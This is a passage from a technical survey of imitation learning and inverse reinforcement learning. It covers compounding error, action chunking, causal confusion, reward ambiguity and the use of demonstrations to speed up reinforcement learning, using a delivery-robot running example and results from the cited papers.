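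The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and that the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task. The second assumption is reasonable when the same network chooses every action. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and DAgger can still do better than cloning. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss can grow with $T$, though not with $T^2$. The guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who sometimes acts differently in the same state, as people do when they write text. With such a demonstrator, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length if every step earns reward.

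Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the clone's loss, adjusted for the total reward available, didn't increase with task length. The pattern was similar but less clear in simple text-generation experiments. The racing kart result doesn't contradict these findings, because the kart's controller was a linear function of a tiny image and probably couldn't have reproduced a person's steering however much data it had.

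### When actions are continuous

In that argument, a mistake is any action that differs from the demonstrator's. A language model can choose exactly the same token as its example, but a robot can't match a steering angle to infinitely many decimal places. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's average error can shrink towards zero while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. The strict definition counts such a learner as always mistaken, so the argument guarantees nothing about how well it performs. Its performance depends on whether small differences from the demonstrator fade or grow.

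A toy version of their argument shows how they can grow. A robot should drive along a line, and $x$ is its distance from the line. If nobody steers, the distance halves at each step. The steering motor may be wired in either of two ways,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering action. An expert uses $u_t=-0.6\,x_t$ with the first wiring and $u_t=0.6\,x_t$ with the second, and either way the distance falls to a tenth at each step. But the second rule on the first robot gives $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$, and a deviation of 1 millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. If the expert never leaves the line during the demonstrations, the recordings look the same for both robots and don't reveal which rule to learn. This robot could play safe by not steering at all. In the construction that Simchowitz and colleagues use, doing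 nothing would be a poor imitation of the expert, so the learner has to commit itself.

The theorem covers systems in which deviations fade quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, and it must produce a smooth policy that chooses one action at a time based on the current state. The policy may add random noise, but only the same kind of noise in every state. For some systems that meet all these conditions, the learner's error when its policy runs for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling. $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

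The result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, even if the learner knows the reward function, so adding a reward to the demonstrations doesn't solve this problem unless the agent can also try out its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues find that more elaborate policies don't help either if uncorrected deviations grow. But they find that plain cloning works when the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path.

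### Chunks of actions and deliberate noise

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out part or all of it before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent mistakes from compounding, even though the robot can't react between observations.

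Suppose the first toy robot has learned the wrong rule and is 10 millimetres from the line, but plans ten actions at a time. The first action pushes the robot the wrong way, to 11 millimetres. Because the robot predicts that this push will bring it almost back to the line, the other nine actions involve hardly any steering, and the deviation roughly halves at each step. After ten steps it is about 0.02 millimetres. If the robot had measured its position and steered again at every step, it would have kept pushing itself the wrong way and ended up 26 millimetres from the line.

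The general theorem assumes that deviations shrink even without feedback to correct them, that the policy responds gradually to changes in state, and that the policy would be stable on the system it implicitly plans for. If these assumptions hold and the chunks are long enough, the error during execution stays within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task. The guarantee applies only if the robot carries out the whole chunk, not if it predicts ten actions and uses only the first.

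For systems where deviations grow on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. While the expert steers, software randomly nudges the actions but records the ones the expert intended. The recordings therefore show how the expert corrects many small deviations. If the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can recover from disturbances, training on an equal mix of nudged and ordinary recordings keeps the error from growing faster than linearly in $T$. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as DAgger, without going back to the expert. Recording the nudged actions as if the expert had chosen them was catastrophic. Chunking also failed catastrophically on the same robot, which isn't stable when left alone.

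| Result | Main assumptions | Effect of a longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | An error rate per step on the demonstrator's states | Extra cost grows at worst with $T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues, DAgger | The expert labels the learner's own states and can recover quickly | Extra cost grows with $T$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert that the learner can represent exactly; one policy for all steps; log loss | None if total reward has a fixed limit |
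| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; unknown but stable system; smooth policy choosing one action at a time | Exponential growth in some problems |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Continuous actions; stable system; long enough chunks | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | Continuous actions; smooth system; expert that recovers | Extra error grows at most with $T$ |

These results are compatible because they concern different settings. A language model choosing among tokens is closer to the setting Foster and colleagues study, and a robot arm is closer to the one Simchowitz and colleagues study.

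It is less clear how often real robots meet the stability condition for chunking. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors after they entered a chunked policy. The errors clearly faded in few states, and they often grew where the rate could be determined. The low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands also affects how errors grow. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) shows that a stiff, lightly damped controller tends to amplify a policy's errors more than a soft, heavily damped one. Low error on held-out demonstrations can therefore be misleading about which robot will work.

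### The demonstrator's ceiling

If one of these methods removed compounding error completely, the robot would deliver parcels as well as the staff did, but no better. Every guarantee above compares the learner with its demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues state that they don't assume the demonstrator is optimal. If staff stop for a minute on each trip to talk to a colleague, the robot learns to stop for a minute too, and training it on more recordings would only make it more likely to stop.

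A learner can outperform its demonstrators when their mistakes are random. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, and the staff demonstrating it take the correct turn at each with probability 0.9. They complete the route without a wrong turn only 12% of the time. A robot that learns these probabilities accurately and always takes the most common turn gets all 20 right. If it instead samples turns in the proportions it learned, it reproduces the staff's mistakes too.

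Copying demonstrations also does not help with mistakes that most demonstrators share, or with a good route that none of them took. Removing the worst demonstrations raises the average quality, but this requires a way to score them, and that score is already a simple kind of reward.

### Causal confusion

A clone can also reproduce the right actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings, a network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It then doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If the dashboard is left out of the input, the network has to learn when to brake from the road.

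To test this, they added the previous action to the inputs in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Every policy predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

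De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave one of them a record of the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
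| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A policy that sees its past actions can match demonstrations well just by repeating them. If demonstrators change the steering or speed at only one step in 20, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time on the recordings. But if it starts from rest, it never moves, because it keeps repeating the action of staying still. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on past actions the copycat problem.

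More demonstrations don't necessarily help. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and another hundred recordings with the bowl beside the cup wouldn't correct that. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also argues that, for today's general-purpose robot policies, more data reduces such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

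De Haan and colleagues' remedy uses a small amount of feedback to find which inputs matter. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, ran it with different subsets hidden, and recorded only the total reward of each run. On the two control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the inputs the expert had used. Asking the expert about selected states also worked there, but not on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that separate neatly into causes and irrelevant factors, which is hard to arrange with camera images.

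Later remedies differ in what they require. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions to find confusing inputs and hides them. It needs neither an expert to answer questions nor a known reward. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking. Moving the bowl between demonstrations is simpler than either method, but someone must first suspect that the bowl is a confusing input.

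Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, say causal confusion remains a hazard because fixes for one case haven't transferred to others. They encountered it when training a small network to correct a large robot model from an operator's interventions. The network had to predict the difference between the operator's action and the large model's. They prove that if the network could also see the large model's action, the task was equivalent to learning the operator's whole behaviour from scratch, however much data it had. The theorem is more about redundancy than about mistaking an effect for a cause. To avoid the problem, they hid the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their full method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

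### What the demonstrator knows and the learner can't see

Hiding inputs is no use when the missing information is what the robot needs. Suppose the corridor is blocked on three days in ten, and a colleague phones the mail room to say so. Staff then steer the robot outdoors. The robot's cameras show the same mail room every morning, so the best it can learn from the recordings is to go outdoors 30% of the time. Choosing at random in those proportions, it takes the same route as staff would have on only

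$$0.7\times 0.7 + 0.3\times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of days. Sometimes it drives into a blocked corridor, and sometimes it goes outside for no reason. DAgger doesn't help, because the expert's new labels depend on the same phone call.

In a common and milder case, the information was visible earlier but the robot doesn't remember it. Many robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames, while people remember what they have just done. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this mismatch is the main reason chunks help in practice. In their comparisons, longer chunks helped when the expert relied on the past, but when the expert used only the current state, the learner generally did best by looking again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, the kind of expert made much more difference than measures against compounding error.

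*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that people don't act on the current view alone. Across 90 simulated tasks, the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues also credit chunking with reducing compounding error and with a benefit like that of averaging several models. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped even when the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this was because the training set was small or the expert often failed, so it is still unclear how much each of the two explanations matters.

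One possible remedy is to give the learner a longer memory. Zeng and colleagues found that with enough past frames, executing long chunks no longer helped, and the policies that took new observations most often performed best. But a longer memory also contains the learner's past actions, which can lead to the copycat problem. Adding history made the driving network worse in 2019, and worries about causal confusion are one reason short memories became standard. A longer memory also can't recover the phone call, because the cameras never captured it. The designer has to give the robot the message or have the staff demonstrate with only the information the robot will have.

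### Recordings without failures

All ten trips in the delivery recordings are good ones, so they don't show which departures from the corridor matter. Suppose one policy takes the corridor 99% of the time and the laboratory 1%, and another takes the corridor 99% of the time and the outdoor path 1%. The designer would object only to the first, but behaviour cloning gives both the same score of $\log 0.99 \approx -0.01$ per demonstration. The penalty for a mistake also doesn't depend on where it occurs, so confusing two actions at the top of a staircase lowers the score no more than confusing them in an empty hallway.

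Corrections fill part of this gap. DAgger's labels and Zhang and colleagues' nudged recordings give examples of getting out of trouble, which the kart and Mario lacked. When an operator takes over from a robot, this also shows that something was going wrong at that moment. Guo and colleagues use only the operator's actions as training examples, but a designer could record the takeover itself as a sign of failure. These methods work only for trouble that the robot has got into while somebody was watching, which makes them a poor way to teach a robot not to fall down a staircase.

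Deliberate examples of failure are safer to collect in simulation, but they need to be labeled as failures, preferably with how bad each one is. Although the designer still has to anticipate the failure, a penalty in a reward function supplies the same information without anyone having to demonstrate it. This is partly why Lu and colleagues add rewards to imitation learning for driving.

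## Where inferring goals from demonstrations falls short

When a pallet blocks the corridor, a robot trained by behavioural cloning has no recorded action to copy. If it had learned why the staff used the corridor, it could look for another way to achieve the same goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because goals often carry over to situations where the recorded actions don't. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. A team used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer a reward function for routes, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

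### The maximum-entropy model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each trip $\tau$ by a list of features $f_\tau$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It assumes the trip's reward is $\theta^\top f_\tau$, a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights $\theta$. The probability of each trip then follows the exponential formula used earlier for the delivery robot, $p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)$, so each extra point of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others.

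The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trips have the same average features as the demonstrations, and the exponential one is the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those averages.

To find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, the algorithm follows the slope of the average log-likelihood, which has a simple form:

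$$\nabla_\theta L = \bar f - \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the demonstrated features. Suppose the delivery robot's features are minutes and entries to the laboratory, and the weights start at −1 and 0. The model then expects trips of 2.3 minutes on average, with 88% going through the laboratory. The staff took 4 minutes and never entered it. The slope is therefore $4-2.3=+1.7$ for minutes and $0-0.88=-0.88$ for the laboratory, so the algorithm makes time less costly and the laboratory more costly. It repeats this until the averages match. Because the staff always took the same route, an exact match would need infinitely large weights, so the designer would also have to penalise large weights.

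Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model was given the start and end of trips it had not seen and predicted the routes. Its routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72% for predictions based on travel time alone. The test used new trips in the same city and did not change the road network.

Once the learner's average feature values match the demonstrators', it earns as much as they do on any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. It can therefore perform as well as they did without finding the right weights, as long as the environment stays the same. The maximum-entropy argument doesn't apply to rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as those computed by neural networks, but Gleave and Toyer observe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the method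 still seems to work well in practice.

### Many rewards fit the same trips

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 100 points to every completed delivery multiplies the numerator and denominator of the exponential formula by $e^{100}$, so the factor cancels. Potential shaping also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same total to every trip from the mail room to the office. If the learner assumes only that demonstrators behave optimally, even a reward of zero for everything fits, since every route is then optimal. The maximum-entropy model avoids that problem because, with all rewards at zero, each of the three routes has a probability of one third, and the probability of ten corridor trips in a row is about one in 59,000.

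Other rewards fit the recordings well but lead to different behaviour. Here are three explanations of the ten corridor trips, all with −1 per minute:

| Explanation | Addition to the model | Probability of the ten trips | Robot's route | Route if the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory is forbidden | −10 for entering it | 0.61 | Corridor | Outdoor path |
| The corridor is pleasant | +5 for using it | 0.61 | Corridor | Laboratory |
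| The staff didn't know of the laboratory | They chose between the other two routes | 0.62 | Laboratory | Laboratory |

More recordings would help if the staff make mistakes in the way the model assumes. About one trip in 20 would then leave the corridor, and nearly all of those trips would go outdoors if the laboratory is forbidden, or through the laboratory if the corridor is pleasant. But if the staff take the corridor every time, another thousand recordings won't distinguish between the two explanations.

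Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward with unlimited data from a demonstrator who fits the model exactly. For a version of the maximum-entropy model that allows for chance events, only two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither affects the ranking of policies in the original environment.

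Differences between rewards that fit the same demonstrations can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to the office floor nine times in ten and to the basement the rest of the time. Reaching the office is worth 1 point and reaching the basement is worth 0, so a ride is worth 0.9 on average. A ride would also be worth 0.9 under a reward that gave 0 for the office and 9 for the basement. If the alternative is a ramp worth 0.5, both rewards favour the lift by the same amount, and no recording can distinguish them. Once a mechanic repairs the lift, a ride is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the wrong one, so a robot trained on the wrong reward starts using the ramp.

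Skalse and Abate prove that any change in how the environment responds to actions, even in a single state, removes the guarantee that the best policy under the inferred reward is also best under the true reward. Changing the discount factor usually removes that guarantee too. These are worst-case results, and an inferred reward may well transfer, but the demonstrations alone can't establish that it will.

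Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly and is still wrong. The reward for each action is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. The model then reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but the reward contains no information beyond that behaviour, so a robot trained on it is no better prepared for a blocked corridor than a behavioural clone.

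### Demonstrations from several environments

If the corridor is blocked during one demonstration and the staff member goes outdoors, that choice is strong evidence against the pleasant-corridor explanation. The outdoor path has a probability of less than 1% under that explanation and 99% under the forbidden-laboratory one. Rawat and Rust cite a general result by Cao and colleagues from 2021, which shows that demonstrations in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways can determine the reward up to a constant. They also point out that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits the demonstrations, so a designer may not need to identify the reward completely.

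The result assumes that the demonstrator has the same goals in both environments and that the learner's model of how the demonstrator chooses is right. A blocked corridor doesn't rule out the third explanation, because staff who have never heard of the laboratory also go outdoors, and would do so in every building where nobody told them about a short cut.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They define a planner $p$ as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, ignorance and bias. Even a learner that knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly still has to find a planner and a reward for which

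$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Every possible reward satisfies this equation with some planner, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The staff might want nothing and use the corridor regardless. They might be perfectly rational, with the sole goal of doing exactly what they did. Or they might want to do the opposite and choose the worst available action every time. The recordings are consistent with all of these, so however carefully the robot chooses its policy, some reward that fits the recordings would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

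Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the simplest planner that fits to its reward gives $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into "ignore the reward and do $\pi$" or "score a point for every action that $\pi$ takes". These empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation. Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation also produces one where the person wants the opposite but plans as if to avoid it. Its program is about as long, so preferring simplicity doesn't rule it out.

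The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are much longer than empty ones because they must specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

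People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that a learner needs some too. The maximum-entropy model already includes one, that people are more likely to take more rewarding trips. This is enough to rule out the possibility that the staff plan backwards, but not to settle whether they were avoiding the laboratory or had never heard of it. Somebody could ask them, but the robot would then have to assume that people report their goals reliably, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such reports change with the order of the questions.

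### Wrong models of the demonstrator

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how plausible assumptions about people can lead a learner to infer the wrong goals. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. In a worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as a rational planner with some random error becomes very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort of doing it. A model that also allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

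Checking the model's predictions may not reveal the error. If somebody spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately. The demonstrator's behavior may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model people's errors assume a fixed policy. Under that assumption, new staff who used the outdoor path for a week before discovering the corridor would seem to have liked the outdoor path.

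Skalse and Abate asked which wrong assumptions are safe. One standard model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the exponential formula to single actions instead of whole trips, which can produce different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Their whole-trip model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives 25% to each of the two routes that share a turn and 50% to the other.

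| Learner's assumption | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, to find the best policies | Any, if the demonstrator's most probable actions are always the best ones and every action has some probability |
| Boltzmann rationality, to rank all policies | Only a wrong value of $\beta$, the demonstrator's carefulness |
| Perfect optimality | None |

Staff who take the best action nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random are therefore safe demonstrators for finding the best policy. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. If a demonstrator discounts at 0.99, their behaviour can't reveal whether the reward contains an extra $0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. At a discount factor of 0.98, only $0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ is sure to leave the best policy unchanged, so there is a remainder of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$.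 This remainder can be any size because $\Phi$ can be. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder adds 10 points per visit.

Assuming that staff knew about the laboratory is a mistake about which options they had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do show that when actions are continuous, an almost perfect model of the demonstrator can still lead to a very wrong reward. But their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

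They then prove a favourable result for policies that respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone favour it over vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. The expected error in the inferred reward weights $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

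Here $\theta^*$ is the true set of weights, $c$ measures how sharply the policies depend on the weights, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the demonstrator's real behaviour $\pi^*$ departs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$. The average is over states the demonstrator visits. Under these conditions, a more accurate model of the demonstrator lowers the upper bound on the reward error.

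Hong and colleagues found this pattern with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged the environment or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily as the researchers moved their assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour.

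These findings are consistent with Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, which removes the ambiguity behind the worst cases. In their experiments, the unknown reward was one number, such as the position of the pad. They measured errors in that number, not in behaviour under new conditions, and they acknowledge that some environments would magnify small errors. Their bound can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a KL divergence of 200, at which the two policies could have almost nothing in common.

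### Learning the human model from data

A designer can collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known instead of assuming how people behave. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do not model how the person behaves. They train a neural network on pairs of behaviour and known reward to predict the reward of any state directly from the behaviour.

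The demonstrated behaviour doesn't have to be a good attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a target, and the demonstrations were gestures towards the target that never touched the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means being at the target throughout, agents trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward and about zero for three imitation methods. In another test, the demonstrator circled a position that was wrong in a consistent way. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored 0.50 at reaching the real target with 8,000 labelled states, and 0.93 with 12.8 million.

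Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the known rewards supply the missing assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. The result requires future demonstrators to resemble those in the training data. In these experiments the demonstrators were all scripts, and somebody who cares about a goal may behave differently from somebody who has been told to pursue it. The inferred reward can also be hacked. Schwarzer and colleagues found false peaks in it when the labelled states didn't cover the places an agent might explore.

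### Keeping more than one reward

A learner can also keep every explanation that fits and give each a probability:

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(R).$$

$P(R)$ is the probability the learner assigns to a reward function $R$ before seeing the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. If the three explanations of the corridor trips start out equally likely, they remain almost equally likely after ten trips, and these probabilities fairly describe what the robot knows.

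The robot still has to choose a route when the corridor is blocked. The outdoor path is worth −7 under all three explanations. The laboratory is worth −12 if it is forbidden and −2 otherwise, which averages −5.3. A robot that maximises the average therefore drives through the laboratory, and would go outdoors only if it put the probability that the laboratory is forbidden above 50%. A robot that prepares for the worst case goes outdoors, but it would also avoid any other room that might be forbidden. The robot could also ask someone, or treat the designer's written reward as further evidence.

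A distribution covers only the explanations that somebody thought to include. The rational-planner model in Steinhardt and Evans's example also assigned probabilities to every level of interest Alice might have in her task. It still ended up assigning high probability to the wrong answer because it could not represent procrastination.

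## Demonstrations as a starting point for learning from reward

A designer who already has a reward function can use demonstrations just to help the agent find reward. The demonstrations don't need to reveal the goal, because the reward function alone still determines what counts as success.

Starting from demonstrations helps most when reward is sparse. In the earlier task of 20 two-way choices, demonstrations could raise an agent's success rate from one try in a million to about one in eight, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from. The agent can clone the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins, keep them in its store of past experience, or start practicing from points partway through them.

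### Cloning before reinforcement learning

An agent usually explores by sampling actions from its own policy, so the actions it tries depend on its initial policy. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go, first learned to predict 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, 2017).

An early example in robotics is DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), which Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They used a simulated five-fingered hand and 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as hammering a nail. With a reward only for finishing, reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress on three of the tasks. With a reward the researchers shaped by hand, it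 took the equivalent of 98 hours of robot time to learn to carry a ball to a target. DAPG learned the same task in less than 6 hours with only the reward for finishing.

Cloning alone usually failed too. The cloned hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations showed how to strike the nail, but the hand couldn't use that information until it had learned to hold the hammer, and by then the cloning was over. DAPG therefore keeps an imitation term during reinforcement learning and multiplies its weight by 0.95 after each round, so about 8% remains after 50 rounds and the reward determines the final behaviour. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later showed that the method also speeds up learning on real hardware.

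The DAPG policies handled changes in the ball's size and mass better than the others. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because the policies trained without them also learned from a different reward.

### Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer

Some algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times over. They estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, by moving it towards

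$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $s'$ is the next state. If the designer computes rewards for the demonstrations, they can go into the buffer like any other experience, so the agent has successes to learn from before it achieves one itself.

Hester and colleagues developed this idea for Atari games in DQfD, short for deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The agent trains on the demonstrations before it starts playing, and they stay in the buffer permanently, while new experience replaces the agent's own old experience. A difficulty is that each demonstrated state comes with only one action. The network's values for the other actions are guesses, and the maximum in the formula picks out the highest guess. Hester and colleagues therefore added a loss that pushes the value of the demonstrator's action $a_E$ above every other by a margin:

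$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

The margin $\ell$ is zero for the demonstrator's action and positive for every other action. Suppose the delivery robot correctly estimates the corridor's value as −4 but estimates −1 for the laboratory, which it has never entered. With a margin of 1, the loss is $(-1+1)-(-4)=4$. It falls to zero only when the laboratory's value is at least 1 below the corridor's.

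DQfD outscored a comparable agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games over the first million steps, and that agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games, DQfD surpassed the best demonstration. However, it keeps applying the margin to demonstrated states throughout training, so the reward never becomes its only objective.

### Starting partway along a demonstration

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018), the agent starts each attempt from a state in the demonstration but never copies the demonstrator's actions. The first starting point is just before the end of the demonstration. Once the agent often succeeds from there, the training program moves the starting point back a little, and it repeats this until the agent starts from the beginning.

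In the task of 20 choices, the agent then has only one new choice to learn at each stage. Salimans and Chen show that training time grows with the square of the number of choices, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it grows exponentially. Ignoring constants, learning all 20 choices takes 400 steps instead of about a million.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one demonstration that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds and left the demonstrated route once to use a key that had reappeared, which the researchers hadn't known was possible.

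The agent needed about 50 billion frames of play. Its average score fell to about 10,000 when the testers made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, and the method worked much less well on two other games. The method also requires putting the environment into any chosen state. This is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot somebody would have to rearrange the objects before each attempt.

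### Results on real robots

Most current work starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train these models by imitation on many tasks, and the models tend to succeed often but not reliably. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines cloning with a replay buffer to make them reliable. If the model does poorly on a new task, people demonstrate the task and the model clones them until it succeeds about 40% of the time. The demonstrations then go into the replay buffer, and reinforcement learning begins. A hand-written detector, which is right more than 95% of the time, gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An operator can take over when the robot struggles, and the corrections also go into the buffer.

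The large model proposes several actions, and a small second network suggests a limited change to each. The robot carries out whichever original or changed action has the highest $Q$ value. The large model continues to train by imitation, so the reward doesn't train it directly.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg, plugging in a string of lights and potting a pool ball. It succeeded in all 30 trials of each task after 14 to 35 minutes of online robot data (19.1 minutes on average), not counting the time spent recording demonstrations.

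| Method | Successes in 30, eight tasks | Successes in 30, four of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| HG-DAgger: cloning plus an operator's corrections | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| DSRL: reinforcement learning on the noise fed into the model | not tested | 19.0 |
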